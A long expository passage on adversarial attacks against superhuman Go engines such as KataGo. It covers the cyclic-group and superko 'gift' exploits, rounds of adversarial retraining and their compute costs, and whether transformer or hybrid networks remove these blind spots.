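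For each layer, the researchers took the largest difference between the activations of two versions on the same board, and divided it by the largest activation in the middle version:

D = max |A(other) − A(middle)| / max |A(middle)|

The division matters because activations generally get larger towards the end of the network, so a difference of the same size is proportionally smaller there. On a real position with a closed loop, all the versions had similar activations up to about layer 11. The newest version then gradually diverged, and the gap became large around layers 21 and 22. When the researchers first averaged each channel over the board, both adversarially trained versions separated from the rest after layer 21.

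The paper numbers the entrance convolution as layer 1 and the 40 residual blocks as layers 2 to 41, so this is about halfway through the network. The early layers seem to have changed little, which suggests that the misjudgement arises later.

Two of the 256 channels in layer 26, labelled M4 and K15, stood out because they differed over the whole board between the middle version and the newest one. The researchers then gave the middle version a board with a closed loop and a matching board with the loop cut, and the same two channels stood out. This happened with both the position built by hand and the one from a real game.

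The channels still differed in the pair where the loop was alive, but by less. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, where the loop was already broken on both boards, so M4 and K15 don't respond so strongly to every moved stone.

### A symptom or the cause?

The researchers warn that layer 26 may not be the source of the problem, because the activations begin to differ in earlier layers. They describe these channels as the place where the effect is strongest.

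A more basic reason for caution is that the channels may only represent who is winning. KataGo's evaluation changes dramatically when somebody cuts the loop, and something in the later layers has to carry that change to the output. A channel that represented "Black is winning" would differ between the two boards, but less when the loop was alive anyway and hardly at all in the control pair, which is the pattern the researchers found. The channels also differ over the entire board, which fits a general evaluation of the position better than a liberty count passed along the stones of one group.

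The experiment compared activations but did not replace them. In Leela Zero, Du found channels that seemed to show a ladder playing out but had no effect on the move. The same kind of patching could test the channels here. If copying M4 and K15 from the board with the cut loop made KataGo judge the closed loop correctly, the channels would be at least part of the mechanism. If KataGo's judgment did not change, they would be a by-product.

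Even a successful patch would not prove that the network counts liberties several times. To prove that, researchers would have to find numbers that add up correctly along an open chain and keep growing on a closed one. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* calls KataGo's weakness against the adversary an interesting subject for this kind of research, but Du did not examine it. A comment under the post recommends starting with eyes instead of liberties. An eye is either there or not, and the network only has to count to two, so there should be fewer patterns to tell apart.

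No published study seems to have done either experiment since.

### Liberties that KataGo already knows

The most obvious objection to Wu's idea is that KataGo doesn't have to count small numbers of liberties, because its input marks every stone whose chain has one, two or three. The ring in the worked example has two, so the input would mark all 16 stones correctly, and a count of 20 would contradict those marks.

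A group with two small eyes may have exactly two liberties and still be safe, so the mark for two liberties isn't enough to determine whether a group is in danger. That also depends on the group's eyes, which the input doesn't count. If the network counts one eye twice, the mark for two liberties is consistent with that mistake.

The marks also apply to chains, not groups. A loop may consist of several chains that the opponent can't separate, each with its own number of liberties. Many loops still have more than three liberties when KataGo makes the losing mistake, and the network has to compute any number above three itself.

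In a fight, players care about how many moves the attacker needs to capture a group, which can be more than its number of liberties if some are unsafe to fill without preparation. The comment under Du's post calls this count "fighting liberties" and says that even experts have no fully rigorous definition of it. The comment suggests that a network might have learned a collection of rough rules that usually work, rather than one general counting method, correct or incorrect. In that case, Wu's counting rule may be one of several that fail on loops.

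### Near-loops, short networks and errors in both directions

KataGo also seems to misjudge some loops with one stone missing. If messages travelled only along solidly connected stones, they would stop at the gap, and the count would be correct.

But a network has to evaluate groups as well as chains. Two stones with a single space between them often count as connected in practice, because their owner can still join them if the opponent tries to separate them. A useful counting rule would have to let messages cross such a gap but stop them at a crosscut, where enemy stones separate the two sides. This would explain why Wu's cuts restored the correct evaluation while a missing stone sometimes doesn't.

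This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence neatly. In one of Wang and colleagues' pairs, the loop is closed on one board and open on the other, where its owner can still close it. If the network treated the two as equivalent, M4 and K15 should have looked the same. They clearly differed, though less than in the other pairs. The researchers suspect the difference was smaller because the group was alive, but the network may also have treated the open loop as partly closed.

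*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tested its short, ten-block convolutional network on 24 of the adversary's games against KataGo. The network predicted who would own the points at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error against the actual owner was 2.58. Predicting 0 everywhere would have given an error of 1, and predicting the wrong owner with full confidence every time would have given 4, so the network was often confidently wrong.

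Ten blocks contain only 20 convolutions. By the formula for the ring, that is enough to count every liberty twice on a loop of 20 stones. On a loop of 40, messages from the two directions would only just meet on the far side, so the count would be about right. Measuring the loops in those 24 games would be a simple test of the hypothesis. If the network is just as wrong about the longest loops, repeated laps at one stone per convolution can't be the explanation.

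Repeated counting should also only make a loop look too safe. But a participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* argues that the errors can go in either direction, as they do with ladders, where engines sometimes chase a stone in a ladder that fails and sometimes try to escape from one that works. Another participant noticed that KataGo would start a complicated ko fight or play elsewhere when it could simply have killed a large group of the adversary's.

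That example doesn't necessarily contradict Wu. If the network overestimates the safety of every loop, it will overestimate its chances of saving its own loops and underestimate its chances of capturing the opponent's. The same mistake will then make it misjudge some losses as wins and some wins as losses. A living loop that the network evaluates as dead would be evidence against simple overcounting. Wu reported that engines often misjudged two-headed dragons, which could provide such cases, but he did not say whether the engines rated them too high or too low.

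### Did self-play leave these fights unexplored?

Another possible cause is the training method. Tseng and colleagues point out that in self-play an engine's only opponent has the same strength and reasons the same way. They suggest that this may discourage exploration and leave the engine stuck with a way of judging groups that works in self-play but fails on cyclic groups.

For example, suppose both sides believe that a black loop is safe. White doesn't try to surround it, Black doesn't defend it, and the loop survives to the end of the game. The result then confirms their belief. Bill Spight made the same argument about ladders.

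This differs from Wu's point about scarcity. Wu thinks that large loops seldom appear in the training games. The self-play explanation would apply even if they appeared often, as long as nobody attacked them. The two explanations are compatible, but some tests could separate self-play from the counting rule:

| Test | If convolutions cause repeated counting | If self-play leaves loops untested | Result |
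|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the loop and keep the rest of the board | The judgement improves | No clear reason for an improvement | It improves |
| Train a convolutional network on human games | It misjudges loops | It judges them better | It misjudges them |
| Train a transformer through self-play | It judges loops better | It misjudges them | It misjudges them |

The ten-block network learned from human games and never played against itself, yet it makes the same mistake, so self-play can't be necessary for it. Strong humans attack loops when they see a chance, but they rarely get one, so human games have the same shortage of examples as self-play games.

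The transformer engine from Tseng and colleagues was vulnerable even though a transformer can connect distant points directly, so the weakness doesn't require convolutions. *Adversarial policies in Go* concludes from this result that convolutional networks are not the root cause. But the result doesn't show that convolutional networks judge loops correctly until self-play training makes them worse at it, and a transformer could learn the same faulty rule if its training data never penalized it.

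A test with larger convolutions is harder to interpret. One of the researchers wrote in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team had trained networks with convolutions larger than 3×3, and that this had not helped. But those networks learned from KataGo's old self-play games, which contained hardly any loops. Larger convolutions would also carry messages round a loop in fewer steps, so they would not necessarily stop the repeated counting.

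Of the proposed causes, the shortage of endangered loops in the training data fits the most evidence, because it applies to both self-play and human games and to both types of network. But it explains only why training leaves a faulty rule in place, not what the rule is. Wu's account is still the most detailed proposal for the rule itself. It implies that if one counting rule causes all these errors, a network that learns to replace it should improve on every kind of loop at once, including kinds it has never seen. Training on one kind of loop may help little with others if the network instead relies on many rough rules.

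## How adversarial training changed the weakness

KataGo began training on cyclic positions in December 2022, but practice with some loops gave only limited protection against others. Researchers tested several defended networks up to May 2024. All of them could beat the original adversary, but each lost many games to a newly trained adversary. The new attacks took more compute, and most worked less well when the victim searched deeply.

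### Starting games in the middle of a loop

Wu left KataGo's network and its inputs unchanged but started some self-play games from positions with a cyclic fight already on the board. KataGo plays both sides from there and trains on the search results and the outcome as usual. If the network rates a loop as safe and the loop dies 30 moves later, the outcome contradicts that judgement.

At first, only 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, which were written by hand and followed the original adversary's strategy. They included contrasting examples, because a network trained only on dying loops might learn that all loops die. Go players online then found other cyclic positions that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

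KataGo already used this technique for other rare positions, such as the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening that early versions misplayed. According to Tseng and colleagues, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from some kind of custom position. This method gives the network much less help than the ladder inputs do, because the network has to work out the rule from examples instead of being given the answer in every position.

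The training worked well against the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, describes a KataGo network from May 2023 that had had five months of this training. Without search, it lost only 5.9% of 2,000 games to the original adversary, whereas the 2022 network had lost every game.

### Three more loops

The researchers then let the adversary resume its training, this time against the defended networks. Continuing to train an existing network in this way is called fine-tuning. It produced three new attacks:

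| KataGo network | Time since adversarial training began | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | With deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The visit counts are for the victim, and the adversary always used 600. The 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games. For comparison, the original adversary won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million.

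The win rates increase from one network to the next, but this doesn't mean KataGo became easier to beat. Each adversary trained against a different victim and for a different length of time. The May 2024 adversary was also better. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%.

All three attacks used loops. The May 2023 adversary moved the loop from the corner to the middle of one side. The December 2023 adversary built almost exactly the same shape inside the loop every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit. The May 2024 adversary made a larger, oblong loop.

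In February 2024, Wu added positions from the December attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the December loop attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. KataGo learned this defence faster than the first one, which had taken several hundred million training steps. But the researchers then fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary against the new network and found the larger loop.

Kellin Pelrine, who had copied the original attack by hand, also tried the new ones against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the attack that had a fixed inner shape, even though KataGo used only 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training* describes the game he won. He had surrounded the loop but still needed to keep KataGo from defending it. At move 277 he filled one of the loop's liberties while threatening to cut off and capture its valuable tail. KataGo gave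 up the tail. It could still have saved the rest of the loop by capturing part of the inner group, but it played elsewhere at move 280.

The larger loop was much easier for him, and he won on his third attempt with KataGo at 4,096 visits. Adversarial training therefore made one kind of attack hard for a human expert to copy, but another still worked after a little practice.

### Two stones as a gift

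The December 2023 network had another weakness that didn't involve a loop. To find a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it settled on loops, and trained it against this network. The resulting "gift" adversary won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits, and the researchers estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

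This simplified position shows how the attack works. The adversary plays Black (X), KataGo plays White (O), and it is White's turn:

```
6  O O O . . .
5  X X O . . .
4  . X O . . .
3  X X O O . .
2  X X X O O .
1  X . O . O .
   A B C D E F
```

Black's group has one eye, at A4. The white stone at C1 prevents a second eye, so the group is dead. White can connect at D1 whenever necessary and later capture everything. KataGo instead plays like this:

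1. White plays B1. The white stones at B1 and C1 now form a chain with one liberty, at D1.
2. Black plays D1 and captures both stones.
3. White would normally play C1 to capture the black stone at D1. But that would leave a white stone at C1 and nothing at B1 or D1, which is the same board as before White played B1. The superko rule forbids it, so White has to play elsewhere.
4. Black plays C1. The empty point at B1 is now a second eye, and the group is alive.

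Go players call this exchange "sending two, returning one", because White normally loses two stones and gets one back. White could still retake after making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, since the board would then be different. The attack therefore works best when White has few such threats.

White would gain nothing from the exchange even without superko. Wu found that the network's raw output didn't take the rule into account. Under positional superko, the version used here, a position counts as repeated if the arrangement of stones is the same. Situational superko also requires that the same player be to move, so it would allow White to retake at C1. The network's predictions were the same under both versions.

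Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises. In nearly all positions, the type of superko makes no difference. Similar shapes also occur fairly often in ordinary games, but the moves come in a different order, which makes the shapes harmless. For example, if White's first stone had been at B1 and the second at C1, retaking at C1 would create a new position, so the rule would allow it.

KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids, but only in the current position. The move at C1 becomes illegal after Black captures, so the mark appears too late to stop White from giving the stones away. Ladder marks have the same limitation when a ladder is still a few moves away.

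*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo, by move 24, estimated its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary later placed stones inside KataGo's territory, where they should have died. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this did no harm. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so another offer there would let its group live. KataGo made that offer at move 344. The adversary captured the stones at move 345 and completed its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

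A loop can be doomed dozens of moves before its capture, but the gift backfires within two or three moves, so a deeper search finds the problem easily. The attack's win rate therefore drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack only when KataGo didn't search at all. He failed at 256 and 512 visits because KataGo offered no gift. He suspects that KataGo has to search the area enough to choose a move there, but not enough to find Black's next moves, and that a human can't control this balance precisely.

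The gift attack was also easier to fix. After Wu added such positions to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so training on loops had probably not caused the weakness.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to wait for someone to find an attack before they could add it to the training data. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attacker with iterated adversarial training, in which the victim and the adversary take turns to improve. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary, and ran nine rounds:

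1. The victim plays 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. When its win rate against the adversary stops improving, the researchers freeze the victim.
3. The adversary trains against the frozen victim until it wins most games or uses up its computing budget.

In self-play the victim learns from both sides' moves, but in games against the adversary it learns only from its own moves. The 18% of games played against the adversary therefore supplied about 10% of the policy's training data. In preliminary tests, a much larger share often made the victim weaker at ordinary Go, and a much smaller share slowed its progress against the adversary.

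With 256 visits, the victim soon beat each new adversary in more than 95% of games, though it rarely reached 100%. The final victim could also beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, as long as it searched at least a little. This is probably because the games from all previous rounds stayed in its training data.

The ninth adversary then trained against this final victim, and won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. The adversary had never trained against a victim with more than 512 visits, so its attack worked against searches more than 100 times as large as those it had trained against.

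Every adversary in the series attacked a loop, but the details changed:

| Round | The adversary's group inside the loop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Small and alive; the victim's loop tends to have an eye |
| 2 | Very large |
| 4–6 | Small, at the edge of the adversary's own territory, where the victim cuts it off |
| 7–8 | Contains one to three kos |
| 9 | A diamond of four stones, which the victim surrounds with a square |

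A human who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat the others, usually by capturing the inner group before the loop runs out of liberties. The victim seems to have had to learn each one separately, since it still lost to the next attack after learning to beat the last.

The training also made the victim slightly weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits on both sides, it lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it had started from. KataGo's developers use far fewer adversarial games, partly because they are less willing to give up strength.

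### An attacker from outside the series

The ninth adversary had developed alongside the victims. An outside attacker would have access only to the final victim, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary under that restriction. The new adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary. Training again led to a loop, but one with an unusual structure.

The researchers called it the "atari" adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari. It encourages the victim to build a loop that contains bamboo joints:

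```
O O
. .
O O
```

A bamboo joint is normally a secure connection. If Black plays on one of the dots, White plays on the other, and the two pairs are connected. But each time White does this, the loop can lose a liberty. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the loop and then threatened the joints. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, made its fatal mistake at move 222, and lost the whole loop on the next move. It could have saved the group by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

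This adversary won 81% of its games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, which passes several times at the start of the game, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. They didn't win at 512 visits just because they searched more than the victim. When the researchers cut the adversary's search from 600 visits to 64, both attacks and the gift attack still won more than half their games.

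So the defended network was safe from these two attacks when it searched deeply. It isn't clear whether training the adversaries longer would have changed that. The atari adversary had stopped improving, but the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work on a single V100) before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with deep search. The ninth adversary's results show that the final victim has weaknesses at 65,536 visits that the atari adversary didn't find.

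### What attack and defence cost

The next table gives the compute used to train each attack, in GPU-days. Each figure includes the compute used to train all the earlier versions from which the researchers fine-tuned the adversary.

| Attack | Training for this attack | Total | Share of the victim's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, against the 2022 network | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% |
| Loop, May 2023 | 1,155 | 3,378 | 13% |
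| Loop, December 2023 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% |
| Gift, December 2023 | about 1,700 | 1,865 | 6% |
| Loop, May 2024 | 293 | 3,671 | 9% |
| Ninth adversary, against the final victim | 1,005 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Atari adversary, against the final victim | 1,237 | 1,401 | 5% |

(The share for the original attack is lower than the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training cost.)

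*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the defences made new attacks harder to find and increased the computing power they required. This is true of the attacks that work against deep search. The three later loop attacks on KataGo took 1.5 to 2 times as much total computing power as the original and won fewer games at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary took more than three times as much and won 59% of games at that setting, compared with 97% for the original.

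This benefit is smaller against an attacker who already has an earlier adversary and only has to fine-tune it, which took just 293 GPU-days for the May 2024 network. Against a victim with little search, the defence increased the compute needed for an attack very little, if at all. The atari adversary needed about 500 GPU-days to win more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, and it reached that win rate sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the undefended network.

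In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the original adversary's win rate against KataGo's defended network from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. They don't specify the network or the number of visits there, but it can't be 4,096 visits, because the highest win rate against any of these networks at that setting was 75%. The 8% fits the May 2024 network. Fine-tuning the original adversary to beat that network took 1,155 + 293 = 1,448 GPU-days, or 7.9% of the roughly 18,400 that KataGo's training took between the start of the defence and May 2024. The 92% is therefore probably the result against the May 2024 network with considerably fewer than 4,096 visits.

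The 8% figure also overstates how much compute the defence used. Nearly all of those 18,400 GPU-days went into ordinary self-play, which KataGo would have done anyway. If 0.3% of the games started from cyclic positions, those games took roughly 55 GPU-days, and the attack took about 26 times as much. This estimate is rough, but the ratio was similar in the nine-round experiment, where training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much.

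Blocking a known attack therefore takes much less effort than finding a new one. The attacker still has the advantage, because a single unblocked attack is enough to win.

### One missing concept or many separate fights?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences fail to generalise. They think that the networks don't represent cyclic shapes as a feature, although amateurs easily learn to recognise them, and that even thousands of games decided by a loop don't correct this. Each new adversary then finds a variation that the training didn't cover.

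Wu puts less weight on the differences between the attacks. He argues that cyclic fights can take an enormous number of forms, and that an adversary settles on whichever one it finds first, because once that works, searching for others would improve its results little. The loop may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. There may also be kos, an outside group in the same capturing race, or a second loop inside the first. Ten such features with two options each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of fight, before counting liberties.

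Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are difficult even for professionals. But self-play produces a huge number of them, so the network learns them fairly well. Wu thinks too little of this knowledge carries over to loops, which need their own data.

These two views overlap. Wu also says that the network generalises poorly from ordinary fights to cyclic ones, and Tseng and colleagues also think that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a complete defence. They differ mainly in what they expect of a good Go player. A human who understands liberties doesn't need a separate lesson for each of Wu's 1,024 cases. But a human can stop and count, which a network can do only to the extent that training has taught it to.

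The tests suggest that the defences generalise to some extent. Over the first four rounds, successive victims became steadily better at beating the December 2023 loop adversary, which they had never played in training. Later victims didn't improve further, and the final one lost only 5% of its games to that adversary. The low loss rate might be partly because the adversary had specialised in another network's weaknesses. But the ninth adversary won 66% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, even though it hadn't trained against that network. So the two networks still shared some weaknesses after quite different kinds of adversarial training.

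This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network learned one correct rule for all loops, but it doesn't show that more data would fail. KataGo's set of positions was fairly varied but made up less than 1% of its games. The nine-round experiment used many more adversarial games, but each round added only one new opponent with a narrow range of loops. No published experiment has combined a large share of adversarial games with a wide variety of loops.

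Soon after the attack became known, a participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* hoped it would be enough for the network to judge loops approximately, because search would correct the remaining errors. This is roughly what happened with the gift and atari attacks, but not with the May 2024 loop or the ninth adversary, which still won about half their games at 65,536 visits.

Finding attacks was the slow part of the nine-round experiment, so faster ways to find them would allow much more varied training. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training the engine against a whole population of different opponents, which might discover loops without a separate attacker. Another option is to let the engine keep learning from its defeats while people attack it. Attackers would then have to keep finding new tricks, whereas the same trick can beat a frozen network thousands of times.

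### KataGo since May 2024

No published study seems to have trained an adversary against a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The newest network tested is the one from May 2024, which was not the strongest type available at the time. On 2 May 2024, KataGo's training site announced the first of a series of larger networks, which was expected to be much stronger. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack the larger networks because they would first have had to adapt their software.

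Ordinary strength is a poor guide to how the newer networks would do, since the May 2024 network was stronger than the 2022 one and still lost most of its games to the new loop. Recent human results don't settle the question either. Ke Jie gave no engine version or test results for the trick he described in his August 2026 livestream, and Shin Jin-seo won his July match with careful play and a two-stone handicap. It is therefore unknown whether the current networks still misjudge cyclic groups, and how much search they need to avoid losing them.

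## Whether another architecture removes the blind spots

Adversarial training gave KataGo new positions to learn from, but its network was still convolutional. In such a network, information about a ladder breaker or the far side of a loop has to travel from neighbour to neighbour. A transformer can connect any two points of the board directly. Researchers have built a transformer-based Go engine, but it also lost to cyclic groups when they attacked it. Networks that mix convolutions with transformer blocks have done better on both loops and ladders, though in less demanding tests.

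### How attention works on a Go board

A transformer for Go keeps a list of numbers for each of the 361 points. Its main operation, attention, updates each list with information from all the others. From the list at each point i, the network computes three shorter lists: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Point i then gives every point j a score,

s(i,j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(i,j)

where d is the length of the query and b(i,j) depends on where the two points lie relative to each other. (There are several ways to supply this information, and this is one of the simplest.) Without it, the network would treat the board as an unordered collection of points and couldn't tell Q12 from Q13. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

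w(i,j) = exp s(i,j) / Σ exp s(i,k)

and point i receives the weighted average Σ w(i,j) vⱼ over the whole board.

A convolution also computes a weighted sum, but over only nine points and with the same weights in every position. The weights in attention depend on the stones, so the result at C3 can depend mainly on Q13 in one position and on C3's neighbours in another. This flexibility takes more computation, because one attention operation compares 361 × 361 = 130,321 pairs of points, while a 3×3 convolution uses at most 3,249.

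For a ladder, one attention layer could do much of the work. Suppose the network has learned to give each stone ahead of C3 on the six relevant diagonals a score of −n, where n is its distance in diagonal steps, and to give every other point a very low score. White has a stone at Q16, 13 steps away, and Black has one at M12, nine steps away. The weight on the black stone is

e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻¹³) ≈ 98%

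The network's representation of C3 therefore encodes almost immediately that the nearest stone is black and that the ladder works. These scores are invented, and the network would have to learn similar ones during training.

Loops are harder, because the network has to combine information from stones in the same group while excluding other stones nearby. Whether two distant stones are connected depends on the stones between them, so one layer can't compute it from the position alone, but several layers could do it quickly. If one layer has linked each stone to those up to two steps away along its chain, the next can combine these links to cover four steps, and the one after that eight. Five such doublings would cover a loop of 40 stones. At each stone, the network could then count the group's liberties once, instead of passing counts round the loop and adding the same liberties again on every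 lap.

If local convolutions cause the weakness, a transformer trained the same way should judge a closed loop about as well as one with a cut. An adversary trained against it should need a different attack. The transformer's ladder reading should also depend much less on the distance to a ladder breaker.

### A transformer that learned only from itself

Tseng and colleagues tested the prediction about loops by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design developed for images. Their strongest version had 16 layers. They kept the rest of the training similar to KataGo's and used only games that their own transformers had played. Earlier transformer networks for Go had learned from the games of humans or convolutional engines, and a network that learns from a convolutional engine's games may also learn the engine's mistakes about loops.

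Training the transformer took 563 GPU-days, roughly a fortieth of the researchers' estimate for the 2022 KataGo network. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same computation per move. The researchers estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move, whereas KataGo's December 2023 network needs only 64 to be superhuman.

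*Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, reports that games against KataGo gave the transformer an estimated rating of 3877 on the scale used for professionals, comparable to the strongest of them. The transformer also ranked among the top players on KGS. With 65,536 visits, it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang by 12 points and won one of two games against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional.

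Li won the first game after opening with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner sequence that KataGo had learned to handle from custom training positions. The transformer had not trained on those positions and fell behind in the corner. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the rematch, which the transformer won by four points. One game is little evidence, but it fits the idea that engines with different architectures can share a weakness when their training data lack the same positions.

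The results against the adversaries were much clearer. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. After fine-tuning against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, more search than the transformer needed to match top professionals.

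The fine-tuned adversary still used loops, but it tended to build small groups inside them and leave very little open space on the board. In one game, it claimed the centre at move 17 and finished its inner group by move 49. The transformer closed a loop around this group at move 248, while the adversary surrounded the loop from outside. At move 255 the transformer captured the inner group, which is usually how a human would escape the trap. The adversary then built a second group inside the loop. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the loop, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

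Kellin Pelrine, playing without computer help, also beat the transformer when it used 65,536 visits. By move 56 he had a loosely surrounded square group to serve as the inside of the loop. He then made sure his outer groups had plenty of liberties, so the transformer would have to respond to the danger early to survive. He began filling the loop's liberties around move 176. After move 208 the loop was lost, and the transformer later resigned.

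Attention connects all points in every layer, so distance across the board can't be the main reason for these mistakes. The transformer misevaluated cyclic positions even on 11×11 boards, where opposite corners are only ten lines apart.

### What the experiment rules out

The experiment shows that replacing the convolutional layers is not enough to remove the weakness, though convolutions may still contribute to it. To measure their effect, researchers would have to train a convolutional network and a transformer on similar data to similar strength, then attack each with equal effort. The 78% win rate can't be compared directly with the original adversary's 97% against KataGo, because the victims differed in strength, training and search.

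The two types of network might also fail for different reasons. Wu's counting hypothesis describes numbers that circulate through a convolutional network, and nobody has examined how the transformer judges loops.

Networks may learn a mistaken rule about eyes. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a common rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for the two-headed dragon, whose two apparently false eyes keep it alive. A network needs only the 3×3 area around the eye to apply the rule. A transformer has access to the rest of the board, but if the rule is right in almost every training game, training will do little to teach it anything more complicated.

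Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem. By the doubling argument, 16 layers are more than enough to connect all the stones of a large loop. Extra depth could still help, because the network also has to identify eyes, compare liberties and work out who wins the race, and training may produce a less efficient method that needs more layers. But it would help only if training also led the network to use the extra layers for loops.

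### Mixing convolutions and attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents ResTNet, a design by Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues that alternates between residual blocks, which detect local patterns, and transformer blocks, which combine information from the whole board. Each board point keeps its own list of numbers as data moves between the two types of block, which preserves exact positions.

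The researchers first compared 11 arrangements of six blocks on a 9×9 board. Each network learned from a million self-play games and then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move. Here are five of the arrangements, with R for a residual block and T for a transformer block:

| Blocks, from first to last | Time per evaluation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 3.1 ms | 54.6% |
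| TTTTTT | 8.1 ms | 39.9% |
| TRRRRT | 4.6 ms | 43.9% |
| RRRTRT | 4.6 ms | 49.1% |
| RRTRRT | 4.6 ms | 60.8% |

The pure transformer did worst of these five, partly because it took more than twice as long as the convolutional network to evaluate each position, so it could search less in two seconds. Starting with a transformer block also hurt, perhaps because attention is more useful once earlier blocks have worked out the local shapes. The gap of almost 12 points between the last two rows is harder to explain, since both networks have four residual and two transformer blocks. The paper's error margins of about two points account for chance in the games but not for differences between training runs, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

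The full-sized hybrid that the researchers tested on ladders has the form RRRTRRTRRT. It was stronger in ordinary play than the convolutional network trained on the same human games, winning 60.9% of its games against another set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6%. It also did better on both of the known blind spots:

| Test | Ten residual blocks | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in predicting who owns the loop | 2.58 | 1.07 |
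| Successful attacks by the original adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Correct predictions of a ladder's result | 59.2% | 80.0% |

Both networks learned from the same games, so a difference in training data can't explain these gaps. A larger parameter count probably can't either, since replacing two residual blocks with transformer blocks reduced the count from 7.1 million to 6.0 million on the 9×9 board.

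### How well the hybrid judges loops

The hybrid's average error of 1.07 is a big improvement but still slightly worse than the error of 1 from predicting 0 everywhere. Its error varied widely across the 24 games. It was above 1 in 11 of them, compared with 20 for the convolutional network. The hybrid was almost perfect in some games, but in one its error reached 3.19, which means it was confidently wrong about most of the loop.

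The researchers had the adversary play 30 games against each network from each of 24 openings. Each opening already had a cyclic pattern on the board, and the network had to find the moves that would save its stones. The hybrid lost fewer games than the convolutional network from every opening. The attack's success rate fell from 93% to 3% in one opening, but only from 57% to 43% in another.

Recognising a lost loop at the end of a game is also easier than saving it earlier. In the last of the 24 games, the convolutional network predicted the final owner with an error of only 0.001. With the same error, it still lost 28 of its 30 games from the opening. The error measures how well a network judges positions near the end, when the fight is largely over, but to defend the loop the network has to recognise the danger while there is still time to respond.

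Tseng and colleagues ran a different test, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with these. The adversary that faced the hybrid had trained against KataGo, with no fine-tuning against the hybrid. The pure transformer also did well against that adversary, but then lost 78% of its games to a version trained against the transformer. The transformer used more search in those games, which should have made it harder to beat. The 23.9% therefore doesn't show how often the hybrid would lose to an attacker that could adapt, though it is high enough to show that the hybrid has the weakness.

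The hybrid's designers suggest that training it through self-play instead of on human games might reduce the rate further. It might, because self-play would make the network stronger overall, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained through self-play remained vulnerable.

### How much attention helps with ladders

The ladder result doesn't depend on an opponent's strategy, so it is good evidence that an architecture with attention can make information about distant stones easier to learn.

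The position of the transformer blocks may explain part of the improvement. In the ladder from C3, a convolutional network can't connect C3 with Q13 until its sixth block, which leaves four of its ten blocks to work out the result. The hybrid's first transformer block is its fourth block, which leaves six. But the convolutional network can connect the two points too, so attention probably also makes the right rule easier to find, as in the example where a single layer selects the nearest stone.

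The hybrid still gave a wrong or uncertain answer for one ladder in five, so it is far too inaccurate to replace KataGo's ladder solver. Attention could help with ladders that the solver can't mark yet because they are still a few moves away, but the experiment didn't test those.

### KataGo's transformers of 2026

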